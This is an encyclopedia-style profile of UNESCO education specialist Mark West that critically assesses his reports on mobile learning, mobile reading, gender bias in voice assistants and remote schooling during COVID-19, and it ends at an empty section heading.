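# Mark West: UNESCO education specialist on technology, learning and gender

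## Education, early work and the mobile learning years at UNESCO

Mark West is an education specialist at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, where he researches and writes about technology in schooling. Outside the agency, he is known mainly for three publications. *Reading in the Mobile Era* (2014) studied people who read books on cheap phones. *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019) covered gender and digital skills, and *An Ed-Tech Tragedy?* (2023) was a long and mostly critical account of remote schooling during COVID-19. Despite that later criticism, West spent his first several years at UNESCO arguing for the use of technology in education, particularly mobile phones.

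### How UNESCO credits its authors

West works in UNESCO's Education Sector, which coordinates the UN's education goals, helps governments strengthen their school systems, and publishes research and non-binding guidance for them.

*Supporting teachers with mobile technology* (Miao, West and colleagues, 2017) lists each contributor's role. Fengchun Miao, who headed UNESCO's unit for information technology in education, conceived and oversaw the projects it describes, co-wrote the text and was its principal editor. West co-wrote the report and helped edit it. Hyo-Jeong So, a professor in Korea, wrote early drafts based on an outside evaluation, and a researcher in Singapore worked on the country case studies. A UNESCO director gave overall guidance, and three peer reviewers read the report. The front matter includes a standard notice that the opinions are the authors' own, are not necessarily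 UNESCO's, and do not commit the organisation.

This makes it a bit hard to tell whose opinions are in a UNESCO report. UNESCO's *Policy guidelines for mobile learning* (2013), which West wrote with his colleague Steven Vosloo, has a similar notice, but they wrote it in the institution's voice, with phrases like "UNESCO believes" and "UNESCO recommends". An advisory committee of UNESCO staff and outside specialists informed the work, representatives of fourteen governments gave input, and members of the public commented on a draft online. Attributing a line in it to UNESCO alone or to West alone is therefore only about half right.

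### Before UNESCO

West is a graduate of Stanford University and a former Fulbright Fellow. According to a biography that the Dhillon Marty Foundation published shortly before March 2017, he used the fellowship to research efforts against corruption in education in Central Asia. It also lists earlier work as a teacher, university lecturer, teacher trainer and journalist. He taught history, according to the publisher's note to *An Ed-Tech Tragedy?* (2025), the commercial edition of his 2023 book.

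Neither of these short biographies gives West's degree subject, the country or dates of the fellowship, the order of the jobs, or the year he joined UNESCO. The earliest firm date is spring 2012, when UNESCO began to release a series of papers that credit him. He was probably there by late 2011, because he wrote in *UNESCO Working Paper Series on Mobile Learning* at the end of May 2012 that the series had taken the organisation more than half a year.

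### The working papers and Mobile Learning Week

The series surveyed how people around the world were already using phones in education. Francesc Pedró of UNESCO conceived it, and Vosloo and West coordinated it and did the day-to-day work, as Isaacs recorded in the acknowledgements to the paper on Africa and the Middle East. Ten of the twelve papers covered five regions, with one paper per region on mobile learning projects and policies and another on using phones to support and train teachers. The other two, called "Global Themes", brought the regional findings together. West wrote the "Global Themes" paper on teachers.

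Michael Trucano, who ran the World Bank's blog on education and technology, wrote in *Surveying Mobile Learning Around the World (part one)* that the papers offered perhaps the most comprehensive overview then available, even though they were not presented as complete.

When West asked readers of an online forum what UNESCO should do next, one who signed as "Concerned African" objected that the Africa coverage had missed the most important projects, among them services on the South African chat platform MXit with nearly 3.7 million learners. The complaint had some force, because UNESCO was asking how small projects could grow and the MXit services had already done so. Shafika Isaacs replied in the same thread that the paper was only meant to be illustrative, but conceded that the reader had "reason to be concerned and disappointed" and that a good deal of activity in French-speaking Africa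 was also missing.

West also coordinated Mobile Learning Week, which the Dhillon Marty Foundation described as UNESCO's flagship conference on technology in education. UNESCO hosted the first one in Paris in December 2011, and contributors to the working papers took part. The 2017 edition, co-organised with the UN refugee agency, was about education in emergencies.

### The 2013 guidelines

The guidelines turned the survey into advice for ministries. West and Vosloo defined mobile learning as learning that uses mobile technology, alone or with other information technology, at any time and in any place. They defined a device loosely to avoid what they called "the quicksand of semantic precision". A device had to be digital, easy to carry and able to go online, and was usually owned by an individual rather than an institution. They also counted as mobile learning some activities that are not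 learning in the ordinary sense, such as running a school system by text message or keeping in touch with parents.

The argument depends mainly on individual ownership. School computers had been expensive, fragile and closely controlled, so projects built on them stayed small. But families had already bought phones. West and Vosloo put the number of individual mobile subscribers worldwide at over 3.2 billion, and phones were common in places where books and computers were scarce. A government that used those phones could therefore reach far more learners per dollar than one that bought machines. West and Vosloo then went through thirteen benefits and ten areas of policy.

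Their best-known advice was to avoid blanket bans, which they called "blunt instruments" that usually obstruct learning, though they accepted bans that a school had thought through. This advice reads differently now that many governments restrict phones in schools. They wanted governments to train teachers before relying on devices, and to provide hardware for students who had none. On gender, they noted that about 300 million more men than women owned phones in low- and middle-income countries, and asked for culturally relevant ways to make phone ownership normal for women and girls.

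The most striking evidence for mobile learning came from a UNESCO project in Pakistan that gave 250 adolescent girls in remote areas a face-to-face literacy course. Instructors then texted the girls reminders to practise handwriting or reread a passage, and sent questions that they answered by text. Before the project used phones, 28% of girls who finished the course got an A on a follow-up exam. With the phones, over 60% did. This is a large improvement on an actual test, but it compares one group with an earlier one. West and Vosloo reported no randomised control group, so better teaching or an easier exam could account for some of it. The phones also supported a taught course, so the result is weak evidence of what a phone does for someone with no teacher.

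Other examples were weaker. One case study praised Nokia Life, a paid information service that the authors said had reached over 90 million people in four countries. It cited the service's reach and price as evidence but included nothing on what users had learned. Nokia had also paid for the guidelines, though that doesn't make the description false.

West and Vosloo cautioned that mobile technology "is not and never will be an educational panacea", and said that long-term comparisons of the cost of paper and digital textbooks had yet to be done. As one of their thirteen benefits, they argued that phones could keep education going when war or disaster closed schools. The pandemic later put this claim to a much larger test, and West returned to it in the 2023 book.

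John Traxler, a mobile learning researcher whom West and Vosloo had thanked for serving on the advisory committee, described in *Mobile Learning Research* how a small and scattered research interest had become a way for many international agencies to deliver their humanitarian missions. He worried that certain concepts and concerns might "perhaps jeopardise" the relationship between the older research community and the newly interested policy makers.

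### Trying it with teachers

Between 2012 and 2014, UNESCO tested some of these ideas in pilot projects in Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan and Senegal that used phones to support working teachers. Nokia funded the projects, with later help from Microsoft, which had bought Nokia's phone business. West's part in the projects is less clear than his part in the papers. According to the Dhillon Marty Foundation's biography, he helped plan and coordinate field projects in Asia and Africa. According to the 2017 report, Miao conceived and oversaw these four projects, and Vosloo managed the one in Nigeria. West, by then an Associate Project Officer, helped write up the results.

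The reason for the pilots was a shortage. The world needed to recruit 24.4 million primary teachers by 2030, and many of those already in classrooms had little training. Phones looked like a cheap way to reach them, but as Miao and colleagues admitted, there was very little evidence at the outset that training teachers by phone was "possible, desirable or effective". (The guidelines had been suitably modest here: they asked governments to explore the idea and to keep face-to-face training.)

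Several of the supposed advantages of phones then proved hard to achieve. Some teachers didn't know how to use them, the networks were less reliable than the planners had assumed, and paying for teachers' access to particular content was logistically difficult. It was often hard to get teachers to engage with the services at all. Hardware also changed so fast that a service built for the phones of 2012 suited the phones of 2014 less well. Miao and colleagues held that these problems did not make the projects fail. That may be fair, but their concluding chapter deals with "perceived impact", which is weaker evidence than a measured change in how teachers taught or what their pupils learned.

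### *Reading in the Mobile Era*

West first received press coverage for a report released on 23 April 2014, World Book and Copyright Day. He was the principal author, and Han Ei Chew, a researcher at the United Nations University, was a co-author. The report came from a partnership between UNESCO, Nokia and Worldreader, a non-profit that distributes digital books. It started from the premise that people who have nothing to read don't learn to read well, or forget how. Some 774 million people could not read or write, and most people in sub-Saharan Africa did not own a book. The Communication Initiative, summarising the report, cited UNICEF data showing that over half of wealthy families in developing countries had three or more books for their under-fives, compared with about 5% of poor families. But some 6 billion of the world's 7 billion people had access to a working phone, and even handsets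 that cost less than 30 dollars could display a book.

To find out who was reading this way, the team ran a survey in Worldreader's phone app from 1 April to 31 May 2013, according to Oleaga (2014) in the *Latin Post*. They analysed over 4,000 responses and also conducted interviews. Flood (2014), in *'Mobile reading revolution' takes off in developing world*, put the number of participants at nearly 5,000. Every account includes Ethiopia, Ghana, India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe among the seven countries, but UN News' *World Book Day* (2014) lists Uganda as the seventh, while The Independent's *Unesco* and Flood list Kenya.

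Sixty-two percent of respondents said they read more now that they could read on a phone. About one in three read to children from their phones. West called this one of his favourite findings and pointed out that the team knew of no portal where parents could easily find suitable children's books. When asked about obstacles, 60% were concerned about the limited choice of reading material and only 18% about using up airtime.

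Men made up 77% of the readers, but women read for far longer. *Mobile phones to prompt reading revolution in developing world*, an article in the United Nations University's magazine Our World, gives averages of 277 minutes a month for women and 33 for men, a ratio of more than eight to one. UN News reported "almost six times", so either the two used different measures or one of them made a mistake. By either ratio, women did well over half of the reading, although they were under a quarter of the readers.

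West told UN News that many people had doubted whether anyone would read full-length books on a small monochrome screen, and that there was now "strong evidence that people throughout the developing world are doing just that". He was right, because showing that a practice exists only requires finding people who do it, and a survey inside a reading app can find them.

The survey is a poor way to show almost anything else. Everyone who answered already had a phone, could read, had found the app and liked it enough to be using it. Worldreader's Business Wire release, *Study Finds Mobile Devices Unlock Literacy Potential*, put the app's audience at nearly 200,000 users a month, so respondents were probably a small, self-selected part even of that group. The survey missed people who had tried reading on a phone and given up. The report's key findings, reprinted in the World Bank's *What we are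 learning about reading on mobile phones and devices*, include that most readers were young and that they tended to have more schooling than is typical. The 62% figure is based on respondents' own impressions of their habits. The survey had no comparison group and did not test whether anyone's reading had improved.

This problem affects the airtime result most. Someone who found data too expensive would have been much less likely to use the app, so the 18% reflects how existing users felt and is very weak evidence of whether cost kept others out. The result for women has a similar problem. West and his co-authors wrote that "once women are exposed to mobile reading, they tend to do it a lot". But in countries where fewer women than men have phones, the women who owned one and looked for books on it may well have been unusually keen readers already. The pattern could be real among these women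 but not hold for women who were simply given a phone.

All of this was fairly well known in 2014, and the report called for research to "evaluate, improve and facilitate this revolution as it unfolds". That wording assumes that a revolution was under way. Worldreader, which sponsored the study and supplied the app, had an obvious interest in positive findings, as did a company that sold phones.

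A later study came closer to asking the people the survey had missed. By the 2020s Worldreader had a newer app, BookSmart, for the family reading that West had said nobody was catering for. EdTech Hub's *Navigating parental engagement with Worldreader's BookSmart in Kenya* (2024) reported on caregivers who had the app for twelve weeks. Only 14.9% had Wi-Fi at home. The rest relied on mobile data, and many could not get access regularly, which made consistent reading hard even though the app also works offline. A shortage of devices at home was another obstacle. One study in one country can't settle the matter, and this one looked at families reading with children, while the 2014 respondents were mostly young people reading for themselves. Still, the researchers saw benefits in the reading, and the obstacles were largely of the kind that only 18% of Worldreader's users had worried about a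 decade earlier.

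## "I'd Blush if I Could": the argument about voice assistants and gender

In 2019 West turned from phones to voice assistants. West, Kraut and Chew (2019) wrote *I'd Blush if I Could* for the EQUALS Skills Coalition, a group led by UNESCO and the German government that works on digital skills for women and girls. The title was one of the stock replies that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, gave to sexist insults. Two of the publication's three parts are mainly about education, but the press mostly covered the third, on voice assistants.

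### Who wrote it

"I'd Blush if I Could" lists West, Rebecca Kraut and Han Ei Chew as authors, and its acknowledgements say West "prepared the publication". Kraut co-wrote the opening policy paper. Chew, who had also worked on the reading report, co-wrote an essay on women in computing degrees and led the statistical analysis. The essay on voice assistants has no named co-author, so West probably wrote most of it, with contributions from Jennifer Breslin and Rachel Pollack. A working group of about thirty people gave input, including Miao and Vosloo from West's mobile learning years.

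Some pages credit the study to Saniye Gülser Corat, then UNESCO's director for gender equality, who didn't write it. She conceived the wider project with Norman Schraepel of the German development agency GIZ and oversaw the work with her colleague Elspeth McOmish. She also spoke for it in public, and UN News' *Are robots sexist?* quoted her and not West. The profile in the University of Bern's *Can artificial intelligence be unbiased?* (2024) says Corat published the "landmark study" in 2019 and doesn't mention the authors. In the same interview, she calls it "our report".

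### The digital skills gender gap

The 2013 guidelines had relied on the fact that families already owned phones. By 2019 devices and data were cheaper, and West and Kraut argued in the policy paper that a lack of skills now explained more of the gap between men and women than a lack of access did. In a study of ten low- and middle-income countries, women were 1.6 times as likely as men to report a lack of skills as a barrier to using the internet. Another study, in rural India, found that most women who owned a mobile phone could only answer calls, and needed their husbands' help to dial a number or read a message.

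"I'd Blush if I Could" opens by stating that women are 25% less likely than men to know how to use digital technology for basic purposes, four times less likely to know how to program, and thirteen times less likely to file a technology patent. These figures are less precise than they appear. The policy paper applies the 25% to "numerous countries", while the summary applies it to women in general. The patent figure matches women's 7% share of technology patents in the G20 countries, but their worldwide share was 2%, which would put the ratio nearer to fifty.

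West and Kraut also said that the gender gap was growing. The difference between men's and women's internet use rose only slightly, from 11% in 2013 to 11.6% in 2017, but in the least developed countries it rose from 29.9% to 32.9%. The change was larger in American computing education, where women went from 37% of students in the mid-1980s to 18%.

Ability doesn't seem to be the cause, at least among children. In a computer-based test of eighth graders in 21 countries, girls scored significantly higher than boys everywhere except Thailand and Turkey, where the difference wasn't significant. But in every country, girls were less confident than boys about advanced tasks. West and Kraut made fifteen recommendations, including hiring targets, better teacher training, role models, and work with parents.

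### The computing-degree paradox

West and Chew's essay describes what they called the ICT (information and communication technology) gender equality paradox. They found that countries with higher scores on the World Economic Forum's gender equality index tended to have a smaller share of women among the graduates of their ICT programmes. Women made up between 40% and 50% of these programmes in Arab countries with low equality scores, but less than a quarter in many countries with high scores, most of them European.

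Stoet and Geary had reported a similar pattern for science and engineering in 2018. West and Chew thought that computing might be different, because its graduates find well-paid work more easily, but they found the same pattern. They declined to explain it, but mentioned two existing theories, one about men's and women's preferences and the other about what students expect a degree to be worth, and remarked that neither is easy to turn into education policy. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the theories are right.

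West and Chew acknowledged that two groups of countries, the Arab states and the richer, more equal ones, drive the correlation. These groups differ in many ways besides gender equality, and any of those differences could be responsible. The measure is also easy to misread. Women's share of computing graduates depends partly on how many men study computing, so it can be high in a country where few women study the subject if few men do either. The publication's summary obscures this distinction by referring to the proportion of women who pursue such degrees.

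A survey on who can write a computer program gave some support, as the gender gap was large in northern Europe and ranged from moderate to non-existent in Arab countries. But people rated their own ability, and the survey covered only three Arab countries. Degrees also don't guarantee jobs. About 25% of women in the Arab region were in the workforce, compared with roughly 50% worldwide.

None of this undermines the policy conclusion. West and Chew told rich countries not to expect general progress on equality to bring women into computing. The correlation is enough to support that advice, though it would not support the much stronger claim that equality puts women off computing.

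### Female voices

The essay on voice assistants argues that companies present the assistants as women, that the assistants obey orders and respond meekly to insults, and that users come to expect the same behavior from real women. It also argues that companies chose these designs and could choose different ones.

In 2019 the claim about female voices was mostly true. Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana had only female voices. Google Assistant was female by default, as was Siri in 17 of its 21 languages. Researchers at EQUALS found that over two-thirds of the 70 assistants they looked at had only female voices. Corat gave the University of Bern a higher figure, "over 90 percent". She may have been thinking of usage, since the four big assistants had over 90% of the market in many countries.

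The companies had also invented personalities to go with the voices. A Google designer told The Atlantic that the team imagined its assistant as a young woman from Colorado with a history degree, who had won a children's quiz show and liked kayaking.

Amazon explained that its research had found women's voices more sympathetic and pleasant. West and colleagues answered that the research on voices is mixed. Some studies find that people prefer deep male voices, some that they prefer voices of the opposite sex, and some that they prefer male voices for authoritative statements and female voices for help. In a later study reported by National Geographic, participants trusted a female voice more for advice about medication, which fits the last pattern. So the companies may have been right about what their customers preferred, which is compatible with West's argument that the preference itself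 comes from a stereotype.

Siri's default male voices in Arabic, British English, Dutch and French are harder to interpret. West and colleagues took them as a sign that Apple was choosing deliberately, though as far as they knew, Apple had never explained the choice in detail. They repeated a guess that users in these markets want a voice with authority, then added that the same countries have a history of employing men and boys as servants. These explanations are in tension, and if a male voice can suggest a servant, the link between service and women is less general than it must be for the argument to hold.

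The neatest example in "I'd Blush if I Could" is a Google television advertisement from 2018 and 2019. A female assistant takes the user's order, and then a male voice, belonging to a system called Duplex, phones the restaurant and makes the booking on its own. The pairing resembles a secretary and her boss, but one advertisement doesn't show that Google always gave the independent role to a man. When the company first demonstrated Duplex in May 2018, it played one call in a man's voice and another in a woman's.

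### Meek replies

Most of the evidence on insults came from Leah Fessler, a journalist at Quartz, who tested the four main assistants in 2017. Siri answered one gendered insult with "I'd blush if I could", and Alexa replied, "Well, thanks for the feedback." Fessler also found that Siri told users to stop only after they had repeated a sexual remark eight times.

By April 2019 Apple had changed Siri's reply from "I'd blush if I could" to "I don't know how to respond to that". West and colleagues reported the change but maintained that Siri's submissiveness "remains unchanged" since 2011. This was too strong, because a flat non-answer is quite different from flirting, and they themselves recommended that assistants "respond flatly" to requests for sexual favours. Their better point was that the assistants very rarely called any remark inappropriate.

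The assistants' responses to insults were changing too. Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* repeated Fessler's test in July 2020. Siri now replied "I won't respond to that" to the same insult, Google Assistant asked the user not to talk that way, and Alexa made a dismissive noise. Alexa still thanked users for calling it pretty. The claim about insults was therefore right about 2017, partly out of date when West published it, and mostly out of date a year later.

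Obedience is another matter, because an assistant that didn't follow orders would be useless. Companies can change only the voice that goes with it.

West and colleagues stretched the argument further in places. They suggested that when an assistant had a woman's voice, its mistakes would make women seem stupid and its short answers would make them seem simple. They also observed that Siri sends hard questions to a web browser, which they described as "often perceived as masculine", citing the names Safari and Explorer. They conceded that the effect of this on children and adults was unclear.

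### Do users carry it over to real women?

The argument depends on the claim that how people treat voice assistants affects how they treat women. If shouting at a speaker doesn't change how people treat women, a default female voice is in poor taste but does little harm.

West and colleagues relied mainly on expert opinion. Safiya Umoja Noble, a sociologist, had called commands to voice assistants "powerful socialization tools", particularly for children. Calvin Lai, who studies unconscious bias, had argued that the more often people encounter "woman" paired with "assistant", the more they will see real women as assistants and penalise women who don't behave that way. Lai's prediction is reasonable, but neither quotation describes an experiment on voice assistants.

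"I'd Blush if I Could" also cited a survey by the software company LivePerson as evidence that people mistake assistants for real women in technology. Only 8.3% of respondents said they could name a female technology leader. Half of those gave a name, and a quarter of the names were Siri or Alexa. About one respondent in a hundred therefore named an assistant, and some of them were presumably joking.

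West and colleagues recommended gathering the missing evidence by studying how far the gender of assistants influences the way men and women behave, online and offline. To test this directly, researchers would have some people use a female assistant and others a male or neutral one, and then observe how both groups treat a woman. Researchers have mostly tested how people treat the assistant itself, which is easier.

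*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) reports an experiment in which 402 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player in this game does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Participants were told that their partner was a human or an AI, and that it was male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. They tended to exploit partners labelled female, betraying them while expecting them to cooperate, and to distrust partners labelled male. According to the paper's abstract, both tendencies were stronger with AI than with humans. LMU Munich's summary of the work, *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, instead describes them as broadly similar for AI and humans, except that participants clearly exploited female-labelled AI more.

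In *Sexism Toward Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Turel and Marx (2026) report similar findings from a larger set of studies, made up of two pilots, four main studies and a follow-up with 1,879 people in total. Participants were sexist towards gendered AI in traditionally feminine, traditionally masculine and neutral tasks. Removing cues such as faces did not always reduce the sexism, nor did showing star ratings for performance.

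How people treat a voice assistant may depend less on its voice than on who is using it. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) describes an experiment with a mock smart speaker that made mistakes during shopping tasks and had a feminine, masculine or ambiguous voice. Men interrupted it more often than women did, whichever voice it had.

These results all concern habits that people bring to machines. They make it plausible that users treat a female assistant worse, but they are not evidence that doing so leads users to treat women worse, because people who already look down on women would produce the same results.

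Two other studies deal with influence in the opposite direction, from machine to person. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), people who had heard an AI use certain words were 16% more likely to use them later with other people, after the AI had gone. This shows that an AI's vocabulary can carry over into human conversation, though adopting words is very different from adopting contempt. *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026) is closer to West's concern. In two preregistered experiments with 2,065 people, humanlike chatbots strengthened a sexist belief among conservative women. But the effect worked through how human and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, which isn't the same as having a female voice, and the experiments measured belief rather than behaviour towards women.

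The idea that using female assistants affects how people treat women is still a plausible hypothesis with little direct support. None of these experiments measured how people treated women after using a female assistant, and "I'd Blush if I Could" describes the harm with more confidence than the evidence supports.

### What the report recommended

The essay has eighteen recommendations. The best known is to end the practice of making assistants female by default and have users pick a voice during setup. Others ask companies to:

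- explore a "machine gender" that is neither male nor female
- programme assistants to discourage sexist insults
- make voice assistants announce that they are not human
- recruit and promote more women, especially in technical teams.

Governments could use public contracts to reward a balance of voices, and they could make it easier for users to switch between assistants.

Companies had alternatives. Kasisto, which makes software for banks, had built a text chatbot called Kai that had no gender and told abusive users to stop. In March 2019 a group of partners released Q, a sample voice pitched between the usual male and female ranges and tested on over 4,000 people. But *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) reports that, across five preregistered studies with 3,684 adults, participants rated products lower when the narrator's voice was ambiguous. The researchers attributed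 this mostly to unfamiliarity and expected it to fade with exposure. That is encouraging for the recommendation in the long run, but it gives no single company much reason to go first.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep gendered voices. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology* (2022) describes work by Ashley Martin and Malia Mason, who began by searching 9,767 Amazon reviews for signs that owners gendered a product and felt attached to it. They concluded that gendering a product increases attachment and reinforces stereotypes.

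This complicates West's suggestion that assistants may be female partly because mostly male teams design them, since a mixed team would face the same market. West and colleagues supported their case by noting that most of Kai's creators were women, but they also quoted Heather Zorn, a woman who led Amazon's Alexa engagement team while Alexa had no male voice of its own. They acknowledged that the links between a company's workforce and its products are "far from straight". UN News left out this caution and presented the lack of women in technical teams as the report's explanation for why assistants are female.

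### Did it change the products?

According to West's biographies, "I'd Blush if I Could" led technology firms to change how their voice assistants project gender. In the version that CARNET published for a 2022 conference, the report "led Apple and other technology firms to make changes". MWC Barcelona's version has "major changes", and OEB's *Mark West* has "changes".

Apple had replaced the reply "I'd blush if I could" before the report came out. Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* attributes that change to the Quartz investigation. West and colleagues similarly credited Quartz and a petition with about 17,000 signatures for the softer replies from Apple and Amazon.

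The default voices are a better candidate.

| Assistant | April 2019, from West and colleagues | 2020, from Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | Female by default in 17 of 21 languages | Female by default in about 27 of the 34 language settings with both voices |
| Alexa | Female only, apart from limited extras | Female only, apart from celebrity voices for some features |
| Cortana | Female only | Male voice added, female by default |
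| Google Assistant | Female by default, male voice available | Default assigned at random, voices named after colours |

Google had changed the most by 2020, though it had started before the report, adding a male voice in October 2017 and announcing six more voices in 2018. About four in five of Siri's default voices were still female, almost exactly the same proportion as before.

On 26 April 2021, Apple released iOS 14.5. Apple (2021) announced that Siri "no longer has a default voice" and that users would choose one when they set up a device. English speakers also got two new voices. The change was very close to what the report had asked for, and Fortune's *Siri, change your voice to a man's* (2021) said that Apple was "finally taking up that advice".

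Apple didn't say that West's report led it to change Siri's default voice. Its announcement refers to a "long-standing commitment to diversity and inclusion" and doesn't mention the report, and neither does the statement that 9to5Mac printed when the change appeared in a test version. The omission is only weak evidence against the report's influence, since a company has little to gain from crediting its critics. The Conversation's *Apple's Siri is no longer a woman by default* said that the move could be read as a response to the backlash over gender bias, and the report was a prominent part of that backlash. Lima and Morisseau (2025), who discuss the report alongside other feminist criticism, wrote that companies changed their assistants' answers because of public outrage. No one has shown that the report led Apple to make the change. It is probably fairest to say that the report added to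 pressure that Quartz and others had started, and that Apple later did what it recommended.

InsideHook's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* summarises an essay in which the law professor Ramona Vijeyarasa counts Alexa and Siri among the assistants that companies code as female. Users can change some of the default settings, but these are still more often feminine than masculine.

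## "An Ed-Tech Tragedy?": the review of remote schooling during COVID-19

In early 2020, the year after the voice assistant report came out, schools around the world closed because of COVID-19 and many governments moved lessons online. CARNET's *Revisiting the promises of educational technologies in the aftermath of COVID-19* advertised a 2022 talk in which West would present findings from a forthcoming UNESCO publication on what went wrong. UNESCO released West's book, *An Ed-Tech Tragedy?*, on 6 September 2023. It is 655 pages long, according to Axios' *UN* (2023), and cites over 1,500 sources, according to After Babel's *An EdTech Tragedy*. Routledge republished the book in October 2025 and offers the e-book for free.

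Sources credit *An Ed-Tech Tragedy?* slightly differently, as they did West's earlier reports. EdTech Hub's library lists West as the only author. Natasha Singer of The New York Times credited "UNESCO researchers" in an article syndicated as *Dependence on Tech Caused 'Staggering' Education Inequality, U.N. Agency Says*, and Future Campus' *How big tech used the pandemic to hijack schooling* credited West and his UNESCO colleagues.

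### Solutionism, tragedy and the question mark

Technology solutionism is the belief that a social problem is best solved by applying technology. West argues that this belief also changes what people take the problem to be. In a passage reprinted in Ravitch's *UNESCO Report on the Dangers of Education Tech* (2026), he describes how ed-tech's purpose shifted during the pandemic. At first it was supposed to keep learning going while schools were shut. When pupils fell behind anyway, the problem became "learning loss", and ed-tech's promoters offered it as a way to catch up.

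This is a good example of people keeping a solution while the problem changes. It doesn't show that the second use was a mistake, because software that can't replace a school might still help a pupil who is back in one.

West uses "tragedy" partly in the literary sense, for a story that began with ambition and pride, went wrong, and ought to end with people recognising what happened. He also means that education went backwards, and he wanted a word that contradicted the many commentators who had said that the pandemic "leapfrogged" or "catapulted" schooling into a better future. Before the book came out, he told ELA Newsportal that he and his colleagues hadn't started with the tragedy thesis but had arrived at it after months of looking at the data.

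*An Ed-Tech Tragedy?* concludes that the bright spots were "vastly eclipsed by failure", as Singer reported, although the question mark in its title presents the tragedy as a premise for readers to judge. The book's summary also describes the tragedy as "premised", and in October 2023 David Hollow, the research director of EdTech Hub, was due to "unpack and interrogate" that premise in a public interview with West. Future Campus called the title's question rhetorical, and After Babel said in 2025 that the question mark was no longer needed.

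### The hopes and the results

West divided the book into three acts, with an "Inter-Act" before the last one. Act 1 covers the hopes for technology in schools. For more than a decade, technology companies and the non-profits they financed had promoted computers and apps, promising that children would learn at their own pace, follow their own interests and get instant feedback. As Singer summarised it, West argues that this overselling made online lessons look like the best response in 2020, even though fairer and simpler options existed.

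Act 2 contains the main case against ed-tech. West argues that most learners were left behind, that inequality grew, and that pupils engaged less and learned less, with some dropping out. He adds that education became narrower, that so much time on screens was unhealthy, and that making and discarding devices harmed the environment. He also argues that private companies gained influence in public education and that surveillance spread.

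The evidence is best on access. By May 2020, 60% of national remote learning programmes relied entirely on internet platforms, and nearly 500 million of the young people they targeted had no internet at home. Singer describes these as about half of primary and secondary students worldwide, but she may mean half of those the programmes targeted, since the closures affected over 1.6 billion learners of all ages. In Pakistan in 2021, only 30% of households said they knew about remote learning programmes, and fewer than half of those had the technology to take part, so under 15% of households could have used them.

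These figures don't depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, because a child with no connection can't attend an online lesson. But they fall a bit short of supporting the chapter's title, "Most learners were left behind". To get from 500 million to "most", West also has to count pupils who had internet but lacked a suitable device or a good enough connection for lessons.

The American figure is weaker. According to the book, a third of school pupils in the United States "were cut off from education" in 2020 because their internet or hardware was inadequate. Many of them probably received a poor education rather than none, since an inadequate connection can still allow some learning and school districts were handing out devices that year.

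West found that learning results stalled or "declined dramatically" when technology replaced classrooms, even among children who had devices and internet access. Buying everyone a laptop would therefore not have fixed the problem. He describes the remote school day as one "less of discovery and exploration than traversing file-sharing systems" and long video calls.

It is much harder to say how much of the decline came from the technology. In *The actual tragedy of UNESCO's "EdTech Tragedy" report*, Jonathan Viner (2023), a consultant who has worked in ed-tech for over 20 years, admits that he isn't impartial, but he rightly points out that families and teachers were also ill, poor or under strain. Test scores were also falling before the pandemic. After Babel, which advocates fewer devices in schools, presents data showing that scores began to drop after 2012 among American 13-year-olds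 and among 15-year-olds across the dozens of countries in the PISA tests. It takes this as evidence against phones and laptops, but the earlier decline also complicates West's claim, because it may account for part of any low score in 2022.

The claim that remote learning harmed children's health has weaker support than the claims about access and learning. West conceded that nobody can pinpoint what part remote learning played in young people's worsening mental health, but added that "this does not mean its impact was neutral". That is true, but it isn't evidence of harm. Viner examined a 2020 study cited by West, which found that children who used screens for more than two hours a day had more depressive symptoms. The study did not separate screen time for lessons from time spent on games or social media. Children who were already unhappy may also have spent more time on screens, and many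 children were lonely in 2020 for reasons unrelated to software.

West is concerned that private companies such as Google and Zoom gained a great deal of influence over how schools worked and brought commercial values with them. He told ELA Newsportal that UNESCO staff had tried to list online spaces under public and democratic control, and that the list was "really short". Wikipedia, one of the best examples, was already 20 years old.

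Viner replied that the book treats small firms and non-profits as if they were Google, and that it gives companies little credit for offering products to schools for free. The first complaint seems fair, but the second is less convincing because a company that gives its product to schools in an emergency also gains users it can charge later. Viner accepted that the book was "on firmer ground" about privacy and security, although he didn't recognise its description of student data as "new gold". He did not dispute the environmental charge.

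### Was ed-tech the cause or a partial remedy?

Most of West's evidence compares remote schooling with ordinary schooling. He wrote that education became less accessible, less effective and less engaging when it moved away from schools and teachers and relied on technology alone. This is a convincing answer to people who thought that technology could replace schools. But most pupils went online after their schools had closed. To judge ed-tech as an emergency measure, we need to know how they would have done with closed schools and no ed-tech, or with closed schools and something else.

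A few weeks after the book came out, Sari Factor, who writes as a supplier of ed-tech, argued in *Stop Blaming Ed Tech for Our Current Education Inequality* (2023) that critics never ask how much deeper the learning gaps would have been without ed-tech. She also complained that they ignore older causes of inequality, mainly poverty. Her second point is less damaging to West, because he wrote that inequalities were "supercharged", which assumes they already existed.

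Evidence that inequality grew is not enough to show that ed-tech harmed anyone, because harm depends on what pupils would have had without it. Suppose a school closes and half of its pupils have internet at home. If the school teaches online, those pupils keep learning and the gap between the two halves grows, but the pupils without internet are no worse off than if the school had offered nothing. West concedes in his own summary that technology "supported the continuation of education for many learners".

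Ed-tech could still have harmed the pupils it didn't reach, either by keeping schools closed for longer or by replacing something that would have reached them. West makes both arguments in the Inter-Act, and much of the book's case depends on them.

West is tentative about whether remote schooling prolonged school closures. He told ELA Newsportal that people believed education "was being taken care of", and that this "may have slowed down" efforts to reopen schools quickly. In the book, he raises the idea as a question. It is plausible, because a minister who thinks online lessons are going well is under less pressure to risk reopening.

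The causation could also run the other way, since a government that expected a long closure had more reason to invest in remote teaching. One way to check would be to compare places with similar outbreaks but different amounts of remote teaching. Even that would be a bit tricky, because West thinks that what mattered was the belief that education was continuing. He said this belief persisted in Africa even though huge numbers of people there had no access at all. Without such a test, the claim is a reasonable suspicion.

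### What else could governments have done?

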